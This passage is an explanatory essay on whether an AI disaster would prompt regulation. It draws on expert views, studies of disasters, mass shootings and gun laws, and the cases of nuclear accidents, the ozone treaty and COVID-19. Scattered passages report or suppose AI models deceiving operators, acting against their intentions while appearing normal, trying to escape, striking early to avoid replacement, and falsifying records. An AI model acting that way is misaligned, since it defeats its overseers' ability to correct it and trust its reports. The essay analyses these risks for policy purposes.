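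The first event to alarm the public may concern the wrong problem. Developers work hardest to prevent the largest harms, so the harm that gets through may be more ordinary, such as a faked video that sets off a market panic. Officials would then consult experts on that problem, draft laws about it and publicly commit to positions on it. Leicht thinks the first time a policymaker has to ask staff "what do we even think about AI" matters more than any later time. He recommends faster ways to detect AI's role in a disaster, and alliances with groups such as unions that may suddenly become central.

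Others see the warnings as cumulative. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the breach might not lead to regulation by itself, but that it came only months after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed American officials with its ability to find software vulnerabilities. The Trump administration had taken office intent on dismantling AI rules, but it began to shift after Mythos appeared. That counts against a strong version of Leicht's claim, because the administration's position was settled and still changed. The change was small, however. An order in June invited companies to submit models for testing but ruled out mandatory licensing.

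### Getting used to harm

People may also adapt to a danger that grows slowly. Gwern connects this to "normalization of deviance", a pattern investigators find behind plane crashes and industrial explosions. A fault occurs, nothing bad follows, and staff tolerate it a little more the next time. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, a researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), applies a similar idea to human control of AI in IST's *Q&A* (2026). A model might first withhold information, then mislead its operators, then act against their intentions, while behaving normally most of the time. Her team proposes that officials watch for predefined indicators instead of waiting for a crisis. On the team's five-level scale, a problem moves from level 3 to level 4 when people may no longer be able to reverse it.

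Leicht first expected job losses to follow this pattern and stay out of the headlines until it was too late to respond. By August 2026 he had largely changed his mind. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he predicted that even a few local cases could "blow up" because politicians on both sides had so much to gain from publicising them. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, said that opposition to data centres had grown out of background discontent without any acute event. If they are right, gradual harm can draw attention, though that attention may go to jobs and electricity rather than to loss of control.

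The response to the Hugging Face breach does not fit easily with a simple habituation theory, in which repeated incidents dull concern. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several earlier incidents that most of Washington ignored, including a largely automated attack on nine Mexican government agencies. On that theory, the July breach should have received less attention than the earlier incidents, but it received more. The article suggests that the messenger may have made the difference, because OpenAI itself stressed that the breach mattered, whereas little-known security firms supplied the details of the Mexican attack. A rival explanation is that the July breach was more severe, since OpenAI's model had also discovered and used a previously unknown software flaw.

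### Eight conditions for success

Some advocates of halting the development of superintelligence (AI more capable than all humans) have turned such doubts into eight conditions that a warning shot must meet. The table applies them to the two disasters people mention most often.

| Condition | Pandemic caused with AI's help | AI-driven attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely: it may well happen | Plausible | Yes, since such attacks already happen without AI |
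| Timely: it leaves time to prevent something worse | Doubtful | Probably |
| Visceral: it makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden: people experience "a moment" | Yes | Not if attacks worsen gradually |
| Unexpected: it gives observers a reason to think again | Yes | Only if unusually severe or sophisticated |
| Attributed: people believe AI caused it | Doubtful | Fairly likely |
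| Producing backlash: it turns people against further AI development | Unlikely | Uncertain |
| Response available: a credible policy already has advocates | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

A pandemic would be shocking enough to serve as a warning, but it could overwhelm governments while AI development continued, using up the time a warning is supposed to provide. It would also be very difficult to prove that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen designed with AI might show no sign of it. An AI company could search its records for the attacker's conversations, but this would work only if it had kept them and the attacker had not split the work among several accounts and models. Even clear proof might not produce a backlash against AI, because AI would probably also help develop the vaccine.

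An attack on infrastructure would be easier to attribute to AI, since investigators can recognise the speed of automated attacks. How strongly people react would depend on what they lose. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped deliveries and panic buying followed. A 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid was more technically impressive and cut off power to about 230,000 people for a few hours, but it drew little attention outside the security profession. The direction of any backlash is uncertain, since people might demand AI defences or direct their anger at a hostile government.

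Two of the conditions deserve some caution. Attribution requires only that people *believe* AI was responsible, so an amplified shock wrongly blamed on AI would satisfy it. The backlash condition defines success by its authors' goal. Someone who wanted better pandemic defences would count those as a success, and Leicht allows that strengthening society in this way may be good AI policy.

The list also makes success look rarer than it may be. If each of the eight conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, a single event would meet them all about one time in six, but the chance that at least one of ten events did so would be about 84%. The conditions are not really independent, because a larger disaster helps to satisfy several at once. The chance of success over many events also depends on whether people consider each one afresh. If Leicht is right that the first event fixes positions,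 or Gwern is right that people grow used to failures, later events matter much less.

### Whether a superintelligence would give warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a halt, think the most dangerous system would give no warning. The book's online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, argues that an AI able to kill everyone would also be able to avoid a clumsy attempt that gave people time to shut it down. It adds that harm does not grow in proportion to ability, so any disaster people survive will probably come from a much weaker system and encourage them to draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping make a biological weapon, for example, companies could reply that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

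The supplement also argues that engineers probably could not learn much from an AI failure. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Developers cannot trace a model's misbehaviour to its cause in this way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. A warning shot might therefore create the will to act without showing engineers what to fix.

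The blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, had already argued that faulty AI could make warning shots almost certain. Flawed systems will come before the nearly flawless superintelligence that theorists concentrate on, and some may attack before they can win. The title refers to a video-game player who charged into battle before his team was ready. Current practice offers some support for the argument, since companies replace models frequently, which could give a model with aims of its own a reason to act early. A system may also be brilliant at one necessary skill and poor at another.

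These positions are closer than they look, because Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker systems will fail visibly. They cite models that deceived people or tried to escape in laboratory tests, but doubt that anyone will draw conclusions from such failures about stronger systems. Their main precedent is COVID-19, which in their view should have prompted a ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, whether or not the pandemic began in a laboratory. As of August 2025, that research continued largely unhindered worldwide, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

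They also give a precedent for the opposite outcome. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. A prepared group might likewise use a minor AI accident to secure a ban on superintelligence. The example supports the value of preparation, but the government also drew a false lesson from a real attack.

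Waiting for a clearer signal can be dangerous. Copple (2024) examined Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* and concluded that the idea of an "unambiguous" warning gives policymakers a false sense of security.

### Acting without a disaster

David Krueger, an AI researcher and campaigner, argues that governments don't need a disaster before they act on AI. He says politicians could wait in most of the cases usually compared with AI, such as oil spills and financial crises, because their own lives were not at risk. A single AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including them, and might come without warning. He thinks leaders who understood this would treat AI as they treat a possible war. His best comparison is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

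The comparison with nuclear weapons supports only half of the argument. Governments recognised the danger early, but they responded by building the bomb, so fear for one's own life can motivate a race as well as restraint. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete disarmament but never agreed on the terms.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up* reported in September that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had backed a slower pace, amid warnings that AI could seriously endanger humanity within six months to a year. This fits Krueger's theory, although the same companies were still racing one another. President Trump dismissed the risks, saying they "won't happen", and insisted on keeping America's lead over China. Krueger can answer that Trump has not yet understood the danger, but unless Krueger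 specifies how to tell whether a leader has understood it, no leader's inaction could count as evidence against his theory.

### Hoping for disaster, and being ready for one

Many campaigners have a moral objection to hoping for a warning shot. They are trying to prevent disasters, and they think it callous to look forward to one just because it would make their work easier. Krueger asks how anyone would explain to the public that experts had let people die because they thought everyone else was too stupid to understand an argument.

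The Friedman essay recommends preparing for an accident, not hoping for one. Anyone convinced that only deaths will move governments still has a reason to regret safeguards that prevent small accidents. Some people prefer to speak of "windows of opportunity", but changing the phrase doesn't remove this bad incentive.

The same campaigners argue that an event warns only people who already know how to interpret it. In the previous section's imagined case, one hospital might at first blame the deaths on a power failure and another on a software update. By the time investigators connected the 11 hospitals to one AI agent, much of the public would have lost interest. Someone who already believed that AI agents might falsify records to reach a goal would recognise the pattern, while others would see bad luck. This argument resembles the coalition framework's claim that people interpret events according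 to their existing beliefs.

Rival interpretations appeared within a day of OpenAI's admission. Hugging Face's chief executive told Kahn and Forlini that defenders needed open models without restrictions, while Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models. If interpretation depends this heavily on prior beliefs, campaigners have to do most of their persuading before the event. This argument would be weaker if a shock could make uninterested people willing to listen for the first time, because campaigners could then explain the event afterwards.

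### What would count against each claim

Gwern points out that the usual definition of a warning shot is circular, because people promise to believe in a risk once an event convinces them of it. A prediction should instead name the event and the expected response in advance, as the Friedman essay suggests for other reasons. It should also say how far the response will go, from attention to enforcement. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani 2025), a study of strategic surprise, places warnings on a spectrum from complete failure to complete success. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* gives an example from July 2026, when members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of advanced AI, two days after OpenAI's admission. They had developed it from a seven-week-old draft. This fits the claim, shared by Kingdon and the Friedman essay, that ready proposals do well, but it shows only that a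 bill was introduced, and the bill may have been coming anyway.

Several other claims are open to testing.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards remove small harms but not large ones | Small and medium harms remain common where safeguards are strong |
| Near-misses draw little notice | Contained incidents lead to as many hearings and bills as harmful ones |
| Attribution comes too late | Investigators usually identify AI's role while legislators are still working on a response |
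| The first event fixes positions | A later event on a different problem moves parties that had already committed themselves |
| People grow used to AI failures | Attention holds steady or rises across incidents of similar severity |
| Only prepared people take the warning | People who received no explanation beforehand change their views as much as people who did |
| Leaders will act to save themselves | Leaders who publicly accept that AI could kill them still oppose limits |

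The test of near-misses needs a fuller record than the public now has, because companies can keep contained incidents private. Requiring companies to report these incidents would make the comparison possible.

The claim that a superintelligence would give no warning is much harder to test. Failed attempts by weaker systems do not refute it, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect those. Only a failed attempt by a system that could have succeeded would refute it, and observers might be unable to reliably tell that system from a weaker one.

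## Statistical studies of disasters and legislation

Both sides of the argument over warning shots rely on individual precedents that suit them. Statistical studies cover many events, including those forgotten because nothing followed. Most of these studies concern natural disasters and mass shootings. In the largest study, countries that suffered worse disasters than usual did not report better policies for preventing the next one.

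### Countries and cities after natural disasters

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) combined records of 10,976 natural hazard events, including floods, storms, earthquakes and epidemics, with policy reports from 85 countries over eight years.

The 10,976 events date from 1970 to 2011. The researchers tested the effects of those from 2007 to 2011 and used the earlier ones only to establish what was normal for each country. For each country, they divided the 2007 to 2011 average by the long-term average, so a ratio above 1 meant a worse period than usual. They did this for the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses, using four baselines of 10 to 40 years. They compared each country with its own past because a flood that would be exceptional in one country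 is routine in another.

The policy measure came from governments themselves. Under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a voluntary United Nations agreement of 2005 on reducing disaster risk, countries scored their own progress on 22 activities from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive). The activities fell into five areas, including early warning, education and preparedness. For each area, the researchers calculated

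change = average score for 2011–2015 − average score for 2007–2011

and then averaged the five results.

Sixty-three countries reported improvement, six no change and 17 a decline. These published counts add up to 86, so one of them must be wrong. Improvement was unrelated to exposure to disasters. Across the measures and baselines, the slope linking disasters to policy change averaged −0.08, and only six slopes were statistically significant. Separating countries by income and type of hazard, or adjusting for their starting scores, made little difference.

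Individual countries varied much more than the average suggests. Chile and Japan are both rich, and both suffered economic losses far above their 30-year averages, largely from earthquakes. Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase in the study, while Japan's did not change. Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual, had the largest increase, 1.55.

The null result is informative, but the method could have missed a real relationship. If a government reformed its policies in 2008 after a disaster in 2007, the reforms would have raised its starting score and made the measured change smaller. Governments also scored themselves, so an official who had given the national warning system a 4 might give it a 3 after a flood exposed its faults, even if the government had since repaired some of them. The researchers checked the scores of only two countries, Chile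 and Swaziland, against other published work. They also left out nine countries with no recorded disasters in 2007–2011, so they compared harder-hit countries only with less hard-hit ones.

The scores also cover only one field of policy. Daniel Nohrstedt points out in Uppsala University's press release on the study, *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected*, that Japan changed its energy policy after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. A researcher who looked only at disaster preparedness would record no response. Similarly, a researcher who counted only laws on AI models could miss new rules for hospitals or power companies that resulted from an AI accident.

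A second study examined specific actions by local governments rather than national governments' self-assigned scores. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) linked 673 disasters from 2013 to 2018 with 3,604 actions that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. Of these actions, 47% addressed a type of disaster that had recently struck the region, as flood defences do after a flood. Another 17% addressed other types of disaster, 16% were general preparations such as evacuation routes, and 20% dealt with wider environmental and social problems.

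Disasters again had limited effects. The number of people killed or affected generally made no difference to what cities did. More frequent disasters at first seemed to produce more action against the same hazard, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for city size, political stability and similar factors. Larger cities and cities in stable countries took more action whether or not they had suffered more disasters.

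Economic losses were the main exception. They predicted more action against the same type of disaster, but only in countries that were politically stable or appointed officials on merit. Wealth may explain this, since rich countries have more property to lose and more capable governments. 227 of the 229 cities in the most stable countries were in high-income ones. The researchers also suggest that financial damage mobilises powerful economic interests, whereas victims' groups have fewer resources. If that is right, an AI failure that cost banks billions might prompt more government action than one that killed people with little influence.

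Cities that had more disasters also took fewer actions against types of disaster they had not experienced. This gives some support to Leicht's worry that a first AI disaster will direct attention to the wrong problem. For example, a government recovering from an AI-assisted cyberattack might neglect biological weapons. However, this is only a correlation, and the cities' reports do not show when each action began, so some actions may have started before the disasters.

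### Mass shootings and gun laws

Research on American gun laws has a stronger design and separates proposed laws from enacted ones. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 enacted laws from all 50 states between 1990 and 2014. They counted shootings that killed at least four people besides the perpetrator, including at least three who were not the perpetrator's relatives or partners, and that were unconnected with gangs, drugs or other crime.

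One study of shootings and state gun legislation used difference-in-differences. If a shooting occurs in Ohio, this method compares the change in Ohio's gun legislation over the following year with the change in states that had no shooting. This removes the effects of permanent differences between states and of national trends that affect every state. The comparison is valid only if the timing of shootings is nearly unrelated to gun politics. Of 32 economic, demographic and policy factors the researchers examined, only unemployment predicted shootings. They also assigned imaginary shootings to states at random 1,000 times and found no sign that their method produced false effects.

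A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in the state where it happened by about 15% in the following year, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by 2.3%. Mass shootings caused only about 0.13% of American gun deaths in the period, yet by a rough estimate, about 125 people had to die in separate gun homicides to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. News coverage is a plausible reason for the difference, since an hour of evening television news after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills. But deadlier shootings also received more coverage, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of coverage.

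What legislatures enacted depended on which party controlled them.

| Outcome in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | Up 48% | Up 11%, not statistically significant |
| Gun laws enacted | Up 32% | Up 7%, not statistically significant |
| Laws that loosen gun control | More than doubled | No significant change |
| Laws that tighten gun control | No significant change | No significant change |

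Republican legislatures therefore responded to shootings by making guns easier to own or carry. Their supporters often argue that armed citizens can stop an attacker, so they see looser gun laws as a solution to the same problem. The year after a shooting at Santa Fe High School, for example, Texas expanded a programme that trains teachers to carry weapons. This example falls outside the period of the data but fits the pattern.

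The working paper's text gives the increase in loosening laws as 115%, but the coefficients in its table, 0.853 and 0.800, correspond to increases of 135% and 123%. By any of these figures, the number of loosening laws more than doubled. Few laws were involved, because the average state passed a law that clearly loosened gun control only about once in four years.

The word "clearly" matters because pairs of readers classified each law from a short summary and agreed only 52% of the time. The researchers dropped the rest, so nearly half the laws are missing. The remaining classifications are fairly reliable, because when both readers called a law tightening or loosening, they matched the researchers' own judgement more than 90% of the time.

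Shootings may still lead to stricter gun control, even though their average effect on tightening laws was not significant. For Democratic legislatures, the margin of error runs from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a third in tightening laws. Shootings that killed ten or more people were followed by significantly more tightening laws under both parties. This finding is fragile because it rests on only 11 combinations of state and year, but it suggests that the worst events may have effects that the average does not show.

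The method also misses any response that spreads across the country, because it treats a change in all 50 states as a national trend. And a law may meet resistance after it passes. The news organisation The Trace counted more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states that had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions, according to the UCLA Anderson Review, a business school publication.

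### Who is organised before the event

Luca and his co-authors considered two explanations for the Republican response: politicians' own preferences and pressure from voters or interest groups. Local gun ownership, as they measured it, did not explain the pattern, which counts against the simplest version of the pressure explanation. Organisation may still matter, since supporters of gun rights were more likely than their opponents to write letters and donate money, and gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. Christopher Poliquin, a co-author, told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expected gun-control advocates to become better prepared to promote specific policies after later shootings.

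Birkland had already made organisation central to his explanation of why some disasters affect the agenda more than others. *After Disaster* compares hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Birkland used news coverage and congressional testimony to trace how attention changed and who took part.

Hurricanes and earthquakes make the most useful comparison. Hurricanes strike the United States often and do great damage, but no strong national community of experts and campaigners was pressing Congress for prevention, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. Seismologists and engineers formed such a community for earthquakes. They had helped to establish a federal earthquake programme in 1977, and they used new earthquakes to argue for research and safer buildings. A disaster thus did more to put prevention on the agenda when people with policy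 proposals were ready to use it.

The organised groups involved in oil spills and nuclear power were also in conflict. A large spill gave environmental groups vivid evidence of harm and an identifiable company to blame. Opponents and supporters of nuclear power had been fighting for years before Three Mile Island, so each side had its own interpretation of the accident. Organisation therefore makes a response more likely, but it doesn't ensure agreement on what it should be.

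Birkland's comparison covers only four hazards, which differ in many ways besides how organised their experts are. For example, earthquakes are harder to forecast than hurricanes, and a spill, unlike a storm, has a culprit. He also mainly measured attention, the lowest step on the policy ladder. Still, the gun study supports the same conclusion using a different method and measuring a higher step. For AI, both studies suggest looking at which groups have members, money and a draft bill before an accident, as well as how bad the accident is.

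### Counting back from policy changes

Researchers who use the advocacy coalition framework usually start from a policy change and look for its causes. *Themes and Variations* (Weible, Sabatier and McQueen, 2009) reviewed 80 applications of the framework over nearly 20 years, and *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) catalogued another 161 from 2007 to 2014. Sixty-seven of those 161 articles dealt with the theory of policy change. *Policy Change* (2017) analyses the 148 policy processes described in those 67 articles, of which 131 ended in change and 17 did not.

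The table shows how often each path to change appeared in the 131 cases. The figures come second-hand from Knowt's *Policy Change*, a set of anonymous study notes on the article, although the totals are consistent with one another.

| Path to policy change | Cases | Share of 131 | Cases where it was the only path |
|---|---|---|---|
| External event | 78 | 60% | 20 |
| Learning | 73 | 56% | 16 |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 | 31% | 13 |
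| Imposed by a higher jurisdiction | 20 | 15% | 2 |
| Internal event | 13 | 10% | 1 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 71 cases involved several paths. External events and learning appeared together 46 times. Eight cases had no identified path, which seems to conflict with the theory that at least one is necessary, though scholars may not have reported it.

The 60% figure is weak evidence of the likely effect of an AI accident. External events include economic change and elections as well as disasters, and an AI accident would normally count as an internal event, which scholars found in only 13 cases. That number depends on which cases scholars chose and how they drew the boundary of the field, so it does not show that accidents are ineffective.

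The framework's founders associated external events with major change and learning with minor change, but the evidence for this distinction is weak. External events appeared in 64% of the major changes, compared with 60% of all changes, and learning appeared in 60% of the minor changes, compared with 56% of all changes. Scholars also labelled only 48 of the 131 changes as major or minor.

Organisation appears here too, since the most common accompanying factor, in 81 of the 131 cases, was that a weaker coalition mobilised. A hurting stalemate, which the framework treats as the usual condition for a negotiated agreement, appeared in only 12 of the 41 negotiated changes. All of these counts depend on the coders' judgement. In *Policy Change and the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, a conference paper on the same 67 articles, Pierce reports that coders agreed at least 80% of the time, but the measure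 that adjusts for chance agreement showed only that reliability was at least moderate.

A larger problem is that 131 of the 148 cases ended in change. Such a sample can show how often a shock came before a change, but not how often a shock led to one. In an invented example, 1,000 shocks produce 30 major policy changes, and another 20 changes occur without any shock. Shocks then precede 60% of major changes, yet only 3% of shocks lead to one. The coalition studies and the 85-country study could both be right in the same way. For the same reason, lists of laws that followed disasters, such as the one in the Friedman essay, cannot establish how likely the next disaster is to produce a law.

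### What an average can hide

Policy usually changes little from one year to the next. Weible's *Policy Dynamics* illustrates this with American budget outlays from 1800 to 2004, in which most changes were close to zero. People who expect an AI warning shot to produce major policy change are therefore expecting a rare exception, which a study of averages is poorly suited to detecting.

A rare but large effect could easily go unnoticed in the 85-country data. Suppose that one unusually severe run of disasters in 20 raised a country's score by two points, a large improvement on a five-point scale, and that the other 19 did nothing. The average effect would be 0.1. In most income groups, countries' scores typically varied by about 0.5 around their average. With 85 countries split evenly into two groups, chance alone would commonly produce a difference of about 0.1 between them. The study could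 therefore have included several countries whose scores rose sharply because of disasters and still shown no overall effect. It is better evidence that disasters don't *usually* improve policy than that they never do.

Short time frames also limit these studies. The gun researchers looked mainly at the year after an event, and the city researchers linked actions to disasters in the previous five years. Both periods are shorter than the ten years or more that Weible and Nohrstedt recommend. A longer period would not necessarily strengthen the case for shocks, because in the city study recent disasters were associated with more action than older ones, which suggests that the opportunity fades.

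The studies' coarse measures add to the uncertainty. A count of laws gives a minor change in record-keeping the same weight as a ban, and a "progress" score may reflect what officials have written down more than what they enforce. None of the studies directly measures whether people became safer.

Applying the results to AI requires further assumptions. Preparing for floods involves millions of households, builders and local officials, while a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. A government can send an order to one company, as the United States did when it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5, so the first response to an AI accident could be much faster than the response to a flood. But this concentration also gives a few wealthy companies a strong reason to oppose a costly rule. Earthquake rules don't face opposition from companies that create the hazard, although builders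 may resist stricter codes.

Gun policy resembles AI policy more closely because organised groups disagree about the remedy. Whether party control would determine the direction of AI laws in the same way depends on how divided the parties are over AI. If an AI system used only in one state's hospitals failed, researchers could test the failure's effect on legislation by comparing that state's later bills and laws with those of its neighbours. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models does not allow this comparison, because legislators in every state learned of it at the same time.

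## Case studies of nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and other crises

Case studies follow a single event closely, so they can show how it led to a law, which an average over thousands of disasters cannot. The cases that come up most often in the AI debate also concern binding agreements between rival countries, which are harder to achieve than state gun laws.

### Three nuclear accidents

Three nuclear accidents had very different international results.

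| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | An American reactor partly melted down after a cooling fault and operator errors | A Soviet reactor exploded and burned | A tsunami cut off cooling and three Japanese reactors melted down |
| Harm across borders | None | Fallout over much of Europe | Contaminated water reached other Pacific coasts |
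| International result | Voluntary safety reviews from 1982 | Two binding conventions within five months | A non-binding action plan |

The Three Mile Island accident mainly changed rules inside the United States. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Its October 1979 *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* recommended, among other things, that no new plant receive an operating licence until a federal agency had approved the state's emergency plan. The industry set up its own safety institute within nine months of the accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes "sweeping changes" in training, emergency planning and plant design.

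How well the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforced its new rules is less certain. The essay *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* cites internal reports that the NRC often failed to inspect plants and that its inspectors lacked the knowledge to see what needed changing. The essay gives the industry's institute more credit for the improvement than the NRC. When the NRC reviewed the reforms ten years later, it reported substantial changes, but some of the work was unfinished.

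The accident's effect on reactor building is also easy to overstate. New orders for American reactors had collapsed years earlier, and utilities had already cancelled many planned plants. CNAS (2025) cites a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide, but unless the analysis fully removes the earlier trend, that figure includes some of the decline that had already begun. AI Impacts, a research group, concludes that the accident reinforced a tightening of regulation already under way.

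No treaty followed, because the radiation stayed in the United States and the American government could fix the problems alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is affiliated with the United Nations, began offering safety reviews to any country that asked.

Chernobyl exposed a problem that no country could fix alone. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing. Two days later, workers at Sweden's Forsmark plant detected abnormal radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure. The IAEA's board of governors took up the matter on 21 May, and government experts worked from drafts of two agreements, one on warning other countries and one on helping them. Governments adopted both in late September. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect on 27 October, just over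 six months after the explosion.

The speed had several causes. Fallout had reached many countries, and its source was clear. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, so Western governments did not have to persuade it to join a new body during the Cold War. Much of the drafting was also complete, because governments were turning existing advice into law. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the early-warning agreement was based on guidelines the agency had published in 1984, which the Soviet Union had helped to write.

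Governments also agreed to fairly little. The notification convention obliges a country to warn others about an accident whose radiation may cross borders, but it does not say how to build or run a reactor. A binding convention on reactor safety came only in 1994. A government could still warn others late under the notification convention if it failed to understand the scale of an accident, which is how the head of the Soviet delegation explained his country's delay. The legal note *Chernobyl* proposed extending the duty to warn from accidents to all nuclear incidents. The closest AI equivalent would be a duty to tell other governments when a dangerous system has escaped its developer's control, which is much less demanding than a limit on building such systems.

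Fukushima received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, and its source was just as clear. It did not lead to a new treaty, partly because the necessary treaties already existed. EUIdeas' *Learning from Chornobyl* describes how the IAEA activated an alert system built on the two conventions of 1986. The lack of a new treaty is therefore partly a sign that the earlier response worked. But the existing treaties are not the whole explanation, because Switzerland proposed a binding amendment on reactor safety after the accident, and governments settled for a declaration instead in 2015.

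### A film released twelve days before an accident

*The China Syndrome*, a film about a power company that tries to cover up a near-meltdown, opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979, twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island. The film was a simulated shock that changed how people saw the real one. *Time* magazine wrote that the plant spokesman's statements sounded as if they came from the script, and *Newsweek* illustrated its coverage with images from the film. Months later, an official report called the film's effect on public perception "immeasurable".

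The accident took up 40% of evening television news in its first week, and around 140,000 people left the area. Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building nuclear plants and 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, about 45% were on each side. Support recovered within a few months and then fell again, partly because the inquiry's report brought a second wave of coverage.

Some of the alarm went well beyond the facts. In one poll, 36% of respondents expected a mushroom cloud, which a power reactor cannot produce, and the radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health. But the danger that the film had dramatised, a meltdown, was real. A company spokesman had said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown", but engineers who examined the reactor years later found that about half of its core had melted. People who took their fears from the film understood what was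 happening inside the reactor better than people who believed the company.

Nobody can say how much of the reaction the film caused, because there was little other news that week, officials kept contradicting themselves, and Americans already distrusted the industry. The film's effect on attention is also much easier to see than its effect on rules. The reforms followed the inquiry's findings on training and emergency planning, which came from investigating the accident.

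### The ozone hole

The agreement to protect the ozone layer is the most encouraging precedent for acting before a catastrophe. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Chemical companies lobbied against regulation for a decade. In May 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which became known as the ozone hole. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in CFCs. The world has since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances relative to 1990 levels.

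The discovery of the ozone hole was a measurement with no identifiable victims, but it could still lead quickly to a treaty because so much was already in place. The United Nations Environment Programme had been organising talks for years. In March 1985, two months before the discovery was published, governments had adopted a framework convention, though it set no limits on CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer and the strongest opponent of a treaty in the United States, began to support one because it expected to profit from substitutes. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, accepted the science and pressed for strong limits, even though the administration generally disliked regulation.

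The treaty was also easier to accept because it began with partial cuts that governments could tighten later and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Some agreement on CFCs might well have followed the framework convention without the ozone hole. The hole's discovery more plausibly explains why governments agreed so soon and on such firm limits.

One important weakness of the ozone case as a precedent for AI is that chemical companies could keep selling refrigerants by switching to substitutes. A company that gave up building a more capable AI model would have nothing equivalent to sell, so it would have more reason to oppose a limit.

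### Chatham House on breaking the deadlock

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that current politics makes binding international coordination on AI "close to impossible". The United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry by treaty, China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models, and smaller powers care more about gaining access to the technology than regulating it. Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They do not want a crisis but want governments to be ready to use one, so they examine three earlier crises to find out what readiness requires.

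The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the main success among the case studies. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, which gave their governments a common interest. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main place for coordination, and governments turned an existing forum of regulators into the stronger Financial Stability Board. New international standards, Basel III, required banks to hold more capital. Regulators began to score the largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and a capital surcharge. Developing countries suffered from the crisis but had little influence over the new rules.

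WannaCry was a much smaller crisis. In May 2017, this malicious program locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and displayed a ransom demand. It disrupted over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost Britain's health service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web address. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks.

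COVID-19 is the case in which a crisis failed to produce effective international cooperation. It killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. Governments nevertheless chose separate and often conflicting responses, disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. In 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, they adopted a Pandemic Agreement. It is legally binding but has no direct means of enforcement. The United States is not taking part, and governments left the sharing of pathogen samples unresolved. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that the agreement's critical provisions are either missing or non-binding.

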